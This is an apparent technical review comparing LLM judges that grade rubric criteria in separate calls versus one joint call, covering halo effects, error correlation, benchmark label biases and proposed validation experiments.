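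Even the gain in agreement between judges appeared on only one of three datasets. On a set of chatbot dialogues, it was smaller than the minimum Han and Kim had set in advance, and on HealthBench they detected no change. HealthBench was a weak test because the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria there, affecting 15% of the verdicts. On the other two datasets, the judges gave one score per quality instead of a verdict on each small criterion, so the results may not fully apply to atoms.

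The paracetamol rule shows how agreement can rise without accuracy. Suppose half of the judges take "clearly" to require a separate warning, while the rule's writer meant only that the user shouldn't have to guess. An editor that sees the disagreement but not the writer's intention could replace "clearly" with "in a separate warning". The judges would then agree, and all would fail the reply on atoms 1 to 4. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

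Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna also shared a misreading of a HealthBench criterion that is met only if the reply asks the user no follow-up questions. Both marked it as met for a reply that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude correctly explained that the reply should fail, but gave the opposite verdict. A rule with several negative atoms, such as "the reply suggests no other painkiller", could trigger the same reversal in each separate call.

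Even clear atoms can miss a dangerous error if none of them covers it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted medical errors into chatbot replies and graded each criterion in its own call. The errors included wrong doses and missed drug interactions, and many left the score unchanged. In a sample of 117 pairs of replies, clinicians judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Criteria that checked specific facts caught more errors, but their writers must anticipate which facts might be wrong, whether the criteria are judged together or separately.

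### Why a remaining cause doesn't justify another

Defenders of separate calls can accept this evidence that the judge misreads some replies in either design and still object to the interference that a shared call adds. In the interference study, Qwen3-32B changed 10% of its HealthBench verdicts when the atoms were reordered. Separate calls would remove that instability whether or not the judge also misreads the replies. Halving the extra correlation between essay scores, as in Sunkavalli's test, is also useful even though half remains.

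The argument from shared misreadings is stronger when it concerns how to spend an evaluation budget. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, separate calls with Gemini cost 1.79 times as much as joint ones. If most errors come from misread replies and unclear atoms, the evaluator could do more good by spending the difference on human labels. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the correctable error in a judge's scores, mainly by adjusting for how harsh it was. For the paracetamol rule, a clinician could label a few dozen replies on the overdose atom. Those labels would show whether the judge accepts "call a doctor if you start to feel ill", which a second call to the same judge probably wouldn't reveal.

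## Which design matches reference labels more often

When the two designs give different verdicts, only a reference label can show which one is right. These labels come from human raters or stronger models, and researchers treat them as correct. Separate judging was 7 to 12 points more accurate on a benchmark labeled by language models, but the two designs were about equally accurate on nine sets of mostly short texts labeled by humans. Much of the difference between these results probably comes from how the researchers chose the items and obtained the labels.

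### The largest reported gap

Pan and colleagues tested both designs on RubricEval, their benchmark of 3,486 atoms from instruction-following tests. Each atom comes with a real model response and a reference label. Two judges checked a sample of the benchmark, with and without writing a rationale before each verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met atoms and on unmet atoms, so guessing scores 50%.

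| | Qwen2.5-32B: separate | Qwen2.5-32B: joint | GPT-4.1: separate | GPT-4.1: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 77.4% | 69.9% | 82.2% | 70.4% |
| Without reasoning | 69.0% | 61.0% | 75.5% | 63.4% |

Reasoning helped both designs about equally, so the gap hardly changed. For GPT-4.1, joint judging with a rationale was still five points less accurate than separate judging without one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to miss some atoms when it checks many in one pass.

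These figures overstate the advantage of separate calls because of how the team built the benchmark. The team started with 20,685 atoms. Four models (GPT-4.1 and one each from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek) checked each response's whole checklist in one call, and the team discarded every atom on which all four agreed. The same four models then judged each remaining atom on its own. If they agreed, their verdict became the label, and the atom joined the EASY set of 2,034. If they still disagreed, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' rationales and judged the atom themselves. The atoms on which those two agreed form the HARD set of 1,452.

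For every atom in the benchmark, at least one of the four models was therefore wrong in a joint call, because their yes/no verdicts differed. The models' joint verdicts in that first pass were at most 75% accurate on average on these atoms, however accurate they were on the full pool. On the EASY atoms, the same models' separate verdicts are 100% accurate because they are the labels.

A filter like this can produce a large gap between two equally accurate designs. Suppose each of the four models is right on 90% of atoms in both designs and gives the same verdicts when rerun in the same design. Suppose also that errors are independent across models and designs. The models would then disagree in joint calls on 34% of atoms. On those atoms, each model's joint verdicts would be 71% accurate and its separate verdicts still 90%. Using unanimous separate verdicts as labels would widen the gap from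 19 points to 29. Real errors overlap between the designs, which makes the effect smaller.

GPT-4.1 was one of the four models, so its score on EASY atoms in separate calls mostly measures how often it repeats its own verdict. Qwen2.5-32B was not, but atoms that confuse four models in a joint call probably confuse a fifth more often than average too. With reasoning, the scores on the two sets were:

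| | Qwen2.5-32B: separate | Qwen2.5-32B: joint | GPT-4.1: separate | GPT-4.1: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 88.0% | 77.2% | 95.7% | 79.8% |
| HARD | 62.8% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 59.0% |

The HARD set is a fairer test because the four models disagreed about these atoms in both designs. The gap there is only 4 to 5 points, and it may be slightly too large because o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read rationales from the separate calls before setting the labels. Joint judging was more accurate in three of the eight combinations of judge and instruction type, including both judges on instructions with a system prompt.

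To check the labels, two people judged a random sample of 160 atoms and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They agreed with the benchmark's labels on 85.0% of the atoms (a kappa of 0.702, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The other 15%, about 24 labels, are in doubt, and that share is about three times the gap on the HARD set. Random label errors would make a real gap look smaller, but errors that match the separate verdicts would create a false gap. Pan and colleagues don't report which kind the disputed labels were.

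The benchmark contains about 17% of the original atoms. If the two designs were equally accurate on the rest, the gaps of 7.5 and 11.7 points would shrink to roughly 1 and 2 points over the whole pool. This is a rough estimate, because balanced accuracy over the pool isn't an exact weighted average of its parts and the discarded atoms have no labels. But the gaps on ordinary checklists are probably closer to 1 and 2 points than to 7.5 and 11.7.

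Another of the team's tests did not use the filter. Three judges graded one model's responses on CFBench, a set of instructions with many constraints. The share of constraints they counted as met ranged from 55% to 80% with joint judging and no reasoning, and from 62% to 74% with separate judging and reasoning. This suggests that the procedure matters on ordinary items too, but the figures combine the effects of separate calls and reasoning, and judges can agree with one another without being right.

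### Comparisons with human labels

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the broadest test with human labels, using both designs on their nine panels. On a criterion with graded levels, a judge's answer counts as correct only if it matches the raters' level. The table shows the accuracy of joint judging minus that of separate judging, in percentage points.

| Panel | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
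|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem, chemistry answers (yes/no) | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench, chatbot replies (yes/no) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| ELLIPSE, learner essays | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
| FED-Turn, dialogue turns | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| FED-Dialogue, whole dialogues | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| HelpSteer2, assistant replies | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| LFQA, long answers to questions | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
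| USR-TC, dialogue replies | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| USR-PC, dialogue replies | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Rao and Callison-Burch count a difference as significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. Joint judging did significantly better with Luna and Gemini on ELLIPSE, and separate judging did significantly better with Luna on LFQA and Gemini on HelpSteer2. Of the other 23 comparisons, 16 were at parity (the 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero) and 7 were inconclusive. After they corrected for making 27 comparisons, only the two ELLIPSE differences were clearly significant. Separate judging's advantage with Luna on LFQA was significant in one of the two corrected tests.

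The ELLIPSE gains probably come from less harsh grading in joint calls, not from a better reading of the essays. All three judges graded more harshly than the human raters. Luna's grades were on average 1.28 levels too low in separate calls and 1.05 too low in joint calls. Gemini also became less harsh, while DeepSeek became slightly harsher and gained no accuracy. Luna's accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Without ELLIPSE, the average differences between the designs are −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, and none is clearly different from zero.

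The two yes/no panels most closely resemble the atoms of a pass-or-fail rule. All six comparisons on these panels were at parity, with 90% intervals within 4.5 points of zero. RiceChem had nearly seven atoms per answer, so the result isn't limited to very short checklists.

In these panels, when Luna's verdict differed between the two designs, the joint verdict was right about as often as the separate one. On HealthBench, Luna's verdicts differed on about 48 of 406 atoms, but joint judging raised its accuracy by only 0.5 points, so the joint verdict was right on about 25 of the 48 and the separate verdict on about 23. On RiceChem, about 97 of Luna's 819 verdicts differed, with the joint verdict right on roughly 45 and the separate verdict on roughly 52.

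Some of those changes would have happened even with the same design. Across all nine panels, 24.3% of Luna's verdicts differed between joint and separate calls, and 13.8% differed when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a sample of the joint calls. For Gemini, the figures were 11.6% and 7.4%. The design therefore affected verdicts, but it had little net effect on accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch built *Autorubric* around separate calls partly to avoid halo effects, but their later data show that separate calls don't improve accuracy on average. However, counting the two designs as equal when they are within 5 points of each other is a loose standard for a safety rule. The results also come from short texts and don't show whether one design passes more bad replies than the other.

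Separate calls have done better on longer inputs. *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (2024) had models decide from medical notes which of 13 criteria for joining a trial each of 86 patients met. Two medical experts had labeled the patients and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54). The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every criterion equal weight.

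| Notes in each prompt | GPT-3.5: separate | GPT-3.5: joint | GPT-4: separate | GPT-4: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the patient's notes | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| One note | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

When the prompt held all of a patient's notes, judging the criteria together scored 0.10 lower than judging them separately with GPT-3.5, and 0.05 lower with GPT-4. With one note per prompt, the gap was only 0.01 for either model. Judging the criteria together on one note at a time also cost $133 with GPT-4, compared with $1,022 for splitting both the notes and the criteria. Both models are old by 2026 standards, but the newer judges that Peng and colleagues tested also lost accuracy from grouped atoms mainly on the longest texts, the coding records.

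### Comparisons with labels from other models

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that joint judging was less accurate in seven of eight settings. The settings combined two judges, two small models in training and two subject areas, medicine and science. Both designs judged the same saved responses, which the small models had written during training.

Joint calls made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct more lenient, so it recognized more met atoms but also passed more unmet ones. The much larger GPT-OSS-20B changed little. Qwen's explanations also supported its verdicts much less often in joint calls, which could mean it was mixing up the atoms. For GPT-OSS-20B, the match between explanations and verdicts improved in some settings and worsened in others.

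Anchoring probably doesn't explain the smaller judge's extra yes verdicts. They were least common near the end of the list, where the judge has the most earlier verdicts in its context. Zhu's finding of frequent errors on the first element of a checklist is also evidence against anchoring, since no verdicts come before that element. Having a long list in the prompt, or having to answer all of it, may make a weak judge less accurate from the start.

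Each reference label in this study is the majority of three yes/no decisions on a criterion, one each from GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper doesn't specify whether these models saw the criteria separately or together, but separate judging was the study's default. If the labels also came from separate calls, any mistakes typical of such calls would count as correct answers and favor separate judging. The comparison would be more convincing if people had labeled a sample of the criteria.

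The study's training results, in which joint judging won 6 of 16 comparisons, favor separate judging less clearly. For one of the models trained on science questions with the smaller judge, joint calls raised the share of response groups with identical rewards, from which the model learns nothing, from 2.6% to 33.8%. Yet its scores fell by only 1.1 and 2.2 points on the two science tests, and the largest loss in any of the 16 comparisons was 3.9 points. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a judge of the same size, each design came out ahead on two of four benchmarks. Training scores are therefore a weak measure of whether individual verdicts are right.

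*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports results that are less favorable to separate calls. The paper compares each judge's HealthBench verdicts with GPT-4.1's. The table shows the results before any special training. Its last column shows how often the joint verdict matched GPT-4.1's on the atoms where the judge's joint and separate verdicts differed.

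| Judge | Separate: matches GPT-4.1 | Joint: matches GPT-4.1 | Verdicts that differed | Joint verdict matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 18.1% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 26.7% | 54% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 12.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 11.3% | 43% |

The last column follows from the others. When two yes/no verdicts differ, exactly one of them matches the reference, so the joint verdict's share is

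½ + (joint agreement − separate agreement) / (2 × share of verdicts that differed).

Joint judging did better for the two smaller judges and slightly worse for the two larger ones. The test set had only about 50 conversations, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that the team used the same GPT-4.1 verdicts for both designs. The paper doesn't specify this, or whether GPT-4.1 judged the atoms separately. Still, these figures weaken the case for treating a judge's separate verdicts as correct, especially when the judge is small.

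### Why the results differ

A joint call that makes a judge more lenient can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the responses. If a share p of the atoms are met, the change in accuracy is

p × (change in accuracy on met atoms) + (1 − p) × (change in accuracy on unmet atoms).

Suppose a joint call makes a judge 5 points more accurate on met atoms and 10 points less accurate on unmet ones. If 80% of the atoms are met, overall accuracy rises by 2 points. If only 30% are met, it falls by 5.5 points. Balanced accuracy, which gives met and unmet atoms equal weight, falls by 2.5 points in both cases.

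This could explain some of the conflict between studies. The responses in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* came from very small models, which probably failed many atoms, so a more lenient judge made more mistakes. On ELLIPSE, the judges had been too harsh, so leniency brought them closer to the raters. For the paracetamol rule, the important figure is accuracy on unmet atoms, which neither an average over nine panels nor a balanced score shows.

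The number of atoms seems to matter less than one might expect. On RubricEval, about three quarters of the atoms for system-prompt instructions came from a source with nearly ten atoms per instruction, the longest checklists in the pool. Yet with reasoning, the gap on these instructions was only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.8 for GPT-4.1. Multi-turn conversations had shorter checklists, of about three to six atoms, but gaps of 15.9 and 25.6 points. Searching for several things at once may be harder in a long conversation, as it was in the medical notes and coding records. The filter could also have affected the types of instruction differently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

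Joint calls tend to change more verdicts for weaker judges, but a judge's strength is a less reliable guide to whether its verdicts improve. Joint calls affected the 3-billion-parameter judge more than GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4. On HealthBench, they changed more than twice as many verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B as for Qwen3-32B. But they increased Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with its reference labels and reduced the 3-billion-parameter judge's. The two studies used different responses and labels, so judge size may not be the reason for the difference.

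Evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Written rationales left the gap on RubricEval nearly unchanged, but in *PRIMEAPE* separate calls scored 3.0 points lower when judges wrote explanations. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, judges reasoned before answering in both designs, which may partly explain the small differences. The study tested high effort only with separate calls, so its data can't show whether more reasoning closes a gap.

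The two short-text studies in which separate judging matched the labels more often in almost every comparison both used model-generated labels. One of them also selected items based on their disagreements in joint calls. Human labels avoid both problems, but if raters score every trait of an essay in one sitting, their labels may contain a halo effect, and a joint judge with a similar halo effect would seem more accurate than it is. This is less likely with specific yes/no atoms, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a particular fact.

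### From atoms to whole rules

All of these comparisons measure accuracy on individual atoms, so they don't show how the errors cluster. None of the studies compares how often the two designs reach the correct verdict on a whole rule.

OpenAI has published a score for whole rules, but only for joint calls. In its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, each a complete rule, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy.

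| Model | Correct on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal OpenAI model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These low scores don't show that joint calls reduced accuracy, because OpenAI didn't test the models with one policy per call. The report also doesn't give the number of policies. If there were five, a score of 46.3% could mean an average error rate per policy anywhere from 10.7% (if no text had more than one error) to 53.7% (if the errors always occurred together). The rate would be about 14.3% if the errors were independent.

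The scores suggest that training on policies matters more than size. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models are fine-tuned versions of the gpt-oss models, and both beat their originals by more than 11 points. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments about policies, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Such training might improve a joint call more than splitting it would, but that also needs testing.

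Separate calls can produce equally low scores. In the main tests of *Multi-Crit* (2025), judges compared two responses to a prompt with an image, using one criterion per call. The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on about 70% of criteria for open-ended prompts and 81% for reasoning problems. But it was right on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended prompts and 53.2% of the reasoning problems. A majority vote over repeated calls raised these figures to just 37.1% and 57.9%.

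On some of the benchmark's prompts, people preferred one response on some criteria and the other response on the rest. On 35% of the open-ended prompts of this kind, o4-mini preferred the same response on every criterion. Each call contained only one criterion and no earlier verdicts, so seeing the other criteria or earlier verdicts could not have caused this. An overall preference for one response is a likely explanation, though separate mistakes on several criteria could sometimes produce the same result.

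### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would compare verdicts on whole rules. An evaluator would take a random sample of responses, without filtering out the easy ones, and have the same judge check every atom in both designs on the same day. Code would then combine the atom verdicts into one verdict per rule. Running each design twice would show how many changed verdicts come from ordinary variation between runs. The sample should include short replies and long records, and the judges should include both a strong reasoning model and a cheap one.

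Human experts could label only the responses on which the two designs give different rule verdicts, without knowing which design gave which verdict. When the verdicts match, both designs are right or both are wrong, so the response adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. Unlike RubricEval's filter, labeling only the disagreements treats the two designs alike, provided that the evaluator divides the difference in the number of correct verdicts by the size of the whole sample.

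If the designs disagree on 10% of rule verdicts, a sample of about 870 responses would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. The experts would need to label only the roughly 87 responses on which the designs disagree. They should report false passes and false fails separately. To estimate the errors the designs share, they would also have to label a random sample of the responses on which the designs agree.

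A smaller version may be possible with existing data. Rao and Callison-Burch's two yes/no panels contain 321 texts with human labels and verdicts from both designs. Combining the atoms under an "all of" rule would allow a direct comparison of rule verdicts, but with so few texts it could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

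## Telling halo from atoms that truly go together

A judge may tend to pass or fail two atoms together because of a halo effect, or because responses that satisfy one atom also tend to satisfy the other. A chatbot that warns about other products containing paracetamol, for example, probably also gives better overdose advice than one that doesn't. In that case, even a perfect judge would return correlated verdicts. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call the real overlap between traits "true halo" and say that separating it from the illusory halo that raters add is an intricate problem.

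Thorndike separated halo from true correlation by making an educated guess at the true correlation. He guessed that general merit and flying skill in aviation officers should correlate at about .25 at most, but in the ratings the correlation averaged .67 across eight raters. The size of that gap depends on his guess. For a rule split into atoms, an evaluator can use labels to measure the true correlation instead of guessing it.

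### Correlated verdicts and correlated errors

The raw correlation is between the judge's verdicts on two atoms across many responses. The error correlation is between its mistakes on those atoms, so computing it requires reference labels. The two correlations can differ widely, as two invented tests show. In each test, the judge checks 1,000 chatbot replies against atom 3 (other products) and atom 5 (overdose advice). For each atom, half of the replies meet it, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time.

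| Number of replies | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply meets both atoms | 400 | 370 |
| Reply meets only one | 200 | 260 |
| Reply meets neither | 400 | 370 |
| Judge says yes to both | 346 | 346 |
| Judge says yes to only one | 308 | 308 |
| Judge says no to both | 346 | 346 |
| Both verdicts wrong | 10 | 50 |
| One verdict wrong | 180 | 100 |
| Neither verdict wrong | 810 | 850 |

The verdicts look identical, with a raw correlation of 0.38 in both tests. When both atoms have the same error rate e, the error correlation is

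(share of replies with both verdicts wrong − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

This gives 0 for test A and (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.44, for test B. No analysis of the verdicts alone could tell these tests apart. The raw correlation is below the true correlation between the atoms, which is 0.60 in test A and 0.48 in test B, because the judge's errors weaken the correlation. So a raw correlation no higher than the true one doesn't rule out correlated errors.

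Error correlation can still miss a halo, as the earlier example showed. A better check is to take only the replies that fail atom 5 and compare how often the judge wrongly passes them on atom 5 when they meet atom 3 and when they don't. Rates of 25% and 5%, respectively, would suggest a halo but not prove one, because replies that meet atom 3 may also come closer to meeting atom 5.

### Removing overall quality

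Without labels, an evaluator can estimate each response's overall quality from the judge's verdicts on it, then subtract what that quality predicts from each verdict. The correlation between what remains for different atoms is called the residual correlation.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* tested whether criteria remain correlated after accounting for a response's overall quality, using 48 responses to each prompt. For each pair of criteria, the researchers estimated a response's quality from its verdicts on all the other criteria, used this to predict the chance of a yes on each of the two, and subtracted that chance from the actual verdict. The correlation between the two differences is called Q3. Because estimation error can itself produce leftover correlation, they also ran the procedure on simulated verdicts that were independent once quality was known. Overall quality explained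 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria, and the average leftover correlation was below the simulated figure on all four datasets.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which applies a similar model to judging search results, reports a larger drop. The raw correlations between criteria averaged 0.60 in absolute value, but the residual correlations (Q3) averaged only 0.12. A Q3 above 0.2 is the usual warning sign.

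These low figures don't rule out a halo, because the adjustment also removes any halo that raises every atom of a response. A high residual correlation doesn't prove there is a halo either, since two atoms may overlap in content.

When correlating two of a response's five verdicts, an evaluator can adjust for the response's quality using only the other three. Subtracting the pass rate across all five from each verdict is a shortcut, but it works worse because the remainders always sum to zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation is −0.25 whatever the judge does.

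Psychologists had similar trouble with human raters. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* had people rate videotapes in which the true correlations between traits varied widely. Only extreme differences between the tapes reliably changed the correlations in the ratings. In *The halo effect*, Fox, Bizman and Herrmann had 125 managers rate good and poor colleagues and found that four common measures of halo were not interchangeable. *Nature and consequences of halo error* suggested a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, because true and illusory halo remained confounded.

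### When the labels are wrong

Labeling mistakes can distort the measured error correlation. Suppose a judge gets each of two atoms wrong 5% of the time, independently, and one person labels both atoms but misreads 4% of the replies, getting both labels wrong on each of those. The judge's measured error rate on each atom rises to 8.6%, and the measured error correlation is 0.40, although the true correlation is zero. Nearly all of the replies counted as double errors are ones the judge read correctly.

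Independent labeling errors don't make unrelated atoms look correlated. If two people each label one such atom and misread different replies, the measured correlation stays at zero. Having a different person label each atom is therefore a simple precaution, though it fails when the same reply confuses both people.

Correlations between judges are more vulnerable to label noise. Two perfect judges would both disagree with every wrong label, so even scattered label noise can make judges appear to share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that label noise could help explain why their judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters.

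Noisy labels can also create false patterns in how a judge treats good and bad work. On Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of that gap would appear even with a perfect judge, because an essay that a human happened to score too low can land in the weakest fifth. To check this, Sunkavalli took English essays scored by two trained people, sorted them by one person's score and compared the judge's scores with the other person's. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth.

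### An audit of essay judges

Sunkavalli's audit, dated August 2026, is also the most careful attempt to compare halo in language models and people. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve judges scored 977 of the Brazilian essays on five competencies. The audit measured halo as the correlation between competencies that remained after a statistical model accounted for each essay's quality, each judge's harshness and each competency's difficulty.

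Estimated halo averaged .264 across the judges and ranged from .15 to .49. The raw correlations were .48 to .79, so much of what looked like halo was probably real quality.

For the human comparison, Sunkavalli used the trained raters of two English essay sets. Their residual halo was .00 to .07 on one set and .26 on the other. The judges' halo was clearly higher than the first group's but not distinguishable from the second's. Compared with the human average of .148, the judges cleared the pre-registered margin of .10 by only .016.

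The comparison had an obvious weakness, because the judges and the people had scored different essays on different traits. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 judges score the English essays on the human raters' own traits and analyzed everyone together. The direction reversed:

| Residual halo | Judges: range | Judges: median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
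| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone rater on either set. But the human figures had also risen, from .00–.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed the raters alone to .36–.59 in the joint analysis, even though the raters' scores hadn't changed. This is probably because 11 judges and two people now defined "quality" together, so anything the people saw in an essay that the judges didn't see counted as halo. Halo figures from different analyses therefore can't be compared directly. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and notes that the check came only after the first result was known.

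All of these scores came from joint calls. Sunkavalli describes the sub-scores as coming from a single call, and the main part of the audit used 84,373 calls, which matches one call per essay, judge and repeat. The main results therefore can't show how much of the halo comes from the shared call and how much from the way the model reads an essay.

The finding that separate calls halved the halo comes from a small follow-up that wasn't pre-registered. Six low-cost judges rescored 125 essays with one call per competency. Median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. The joint calls had asked for only scores, in at most 100 tokens, so written explanations can't have carried the influence from one competency to the next. Lower halo doesn't guarantee better verdicts, since separate calls with explanations were less accurate than joint ones in *PRIMEAPE*.

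### Human raters who score one trait at a time

Psychologists tested a version of separate judging long before language models. In 1925 Symonds suggested rating everyone on one trait before starting the next, instead of rating one person on every trait. Johnson and Vidulich (1956), in *Experimental Manipulation of the Halo Effect*, had two groups of 18 people rate five well-known individuals on five traits. The first group rated one individual a day on all the traits, and the second rated all the individuals on one trait a day. The second group showed significantly less halo.

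Later work mostly failed to repeat this. *The Effects of Halo Reduction Training on Individuals Varying in Cognitive Complexity* (Dandage, 1978) lists five other studies from 1956 to 1977 that found about the same halo in either order. *Does the assessment center scoring method affect the cross-situational consistency of ratings?* (Harris, Becker and Smith, 1993) also found similar correlations whether assessors of job candidates organized their scoring by trait or by exercise.

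*Impact of common rater variance on construct validity* (2002) reports two studies of assessment centers, with samples of 200 and 52. Correlations between traits fell when each assessor rated only one trait per exercise.

The largest of these comparisons, *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012), used 2,000 seventh-grade essays. Four groups of 40 raters each scored a single trait, and a fifth group of 40 scored all four. The correlations between traits ranged from .42 to .63 (average .54) with single-trait raters and from .55 to .75 (average .67) with all-trait raters. When the scores for one trait came from single-trait raters and the scores for the other came from all-trait raters, the average correlation was .52. So the extra correlation appeared only when the same raters had scored both traits.

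Lai and colleagues didn't assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in age. Still, the all-trait raters agreed less with one another on each trait than the single-trait raters did (.39 to .49, compared with .47 to .55), and noisier scores would normally lower the correlations between traits, not raise them. The single-trait raters' scores also showed some dependence that the traits didn't explain, which Lai and colleagues found odd. An overall impression of the essay could explain part of it.

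Separate calls to a language model resemble both kinds of experiment. Each call starts fresh, as a new rater would, but the same model answers every call, as if one rater were doing all the ratings. The human studies therefore give reason to expect that separate calls will reduce halo somewhat but not remove it, and Sunkavalli's follow-up is consistent with this.

### A test for one's own rule

An evaluator can measure these effects for a particular rule and judge. The sample sizes below are rough estimates for a rule with five atoms and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

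Repeating both designs measures the ordinary variation between runs. The evaluator should look at this variation separately for each atom. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges that chose the better of two responses changed about 14% of their verdicts on a rerun, but the rate was zero on many questions and reached 56% on one.

**Comparing errors on labeled replies** isolates the net effect of the shared call and shows how much clustering survives without it. The evaluator calculates the error correlation in each design, along with the false-yes rate on each atom when another atom is met and when it isn't. Every reply needs labels, even those on which the designs agree. About 200 labeled replies would be enough to detect a drop in the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.22, which the misreading model predicts for an unstable judge. Detecting a drop to only 0.42, which it predicts for a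 more stable judge, would take thousands.

**Shuffling the atoms** tests whether their order affects the verdicts, and it needs no labels. If shuffling changes more verdicts than repeating the same prompt does, the extra changes come from the order. Fifty replies are plenty if shuffling changes 10% of verdicts and repeating changes 2%, as with the steadier open models. If repeating already changes 13%, detecting an extra 5 points takes about 200 replies. Comparing an atom's verdict when it is listed first with its verdict when it is listed later also tests for anchoring. Adding atoms from an unrelated rule, as in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tests for distraction.

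**Editing one atom at a time** is the cleanest test for halo, because the evaluator controls what is true. For example, a reply might give poor overdose advice and also omit the gap between doses. Replacing "call a doctor if you start to feel ill" with "get medical help at once, even if you feel well" changes the correct verdict on atom 5 only. If the judge then also accepts the missing dose gap more often, the edit has affected a verdict it should not have changed. Replies that still fail another atom are the most useful, because halo can't raise the pass rate on an atom the judge already passes.

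Hu and colleagues followed the same logic with their damaged texts. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which tests whether proposed criteria are worth keeping, edits answers in both directions, changing one from meeting a criterion to breaking it and another from breaking it to meeting it. Doing both guards against the possibility that editing itself makes a text worse.

A person needs to confirm that the edit changes exactly one atom, since new advice to see a doctor could also affect the liver disease atom. The evaluator also needs to make a neutral edit, such as "phone a doctor if you begin to feel unwell", to measure how much verdicts change when only the wording does. The first edit should change the verdict on the atom it targets. If it doesn't, the judge isn't applying that atom, the failure Bagaria and colleagues tested for.

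Running the edits with both separate calls and a shared call distinguishes the halo that remains in separate calls from any that the shared call adds. To detect a net rise of 3 percentage points in the share of yes verdicts on the other four atoms, the evaluator needs about 110 edited replies if 5% of those verdicts change in either direction, and about 300 if 14% do. Testing whether the rise differs between the two designs takes roughly twice as many replies, and more if the changes are concentrated in a few replies.

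Counting false passes and false fails on the rule in each design shows whether the halo and the clustering matter for the decision. About 65 replies that each fail one atom would be enough to tell a false pass rate of 24%, as in the earlier halo example, from the 6.6% expected without a halo. Showing that false passes are rare takes more replies. If the judge passes none of 100 replies that should fail, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 such replies with no false passes.

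If one reply in ten breaks the rule, a random sample needs about 1,000 replies to include 100 that break it. Editing replies to break the rule produces these cases faster, and their labels are known in advance. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one, so the evaluator should report results for edited and unedited replies separately.
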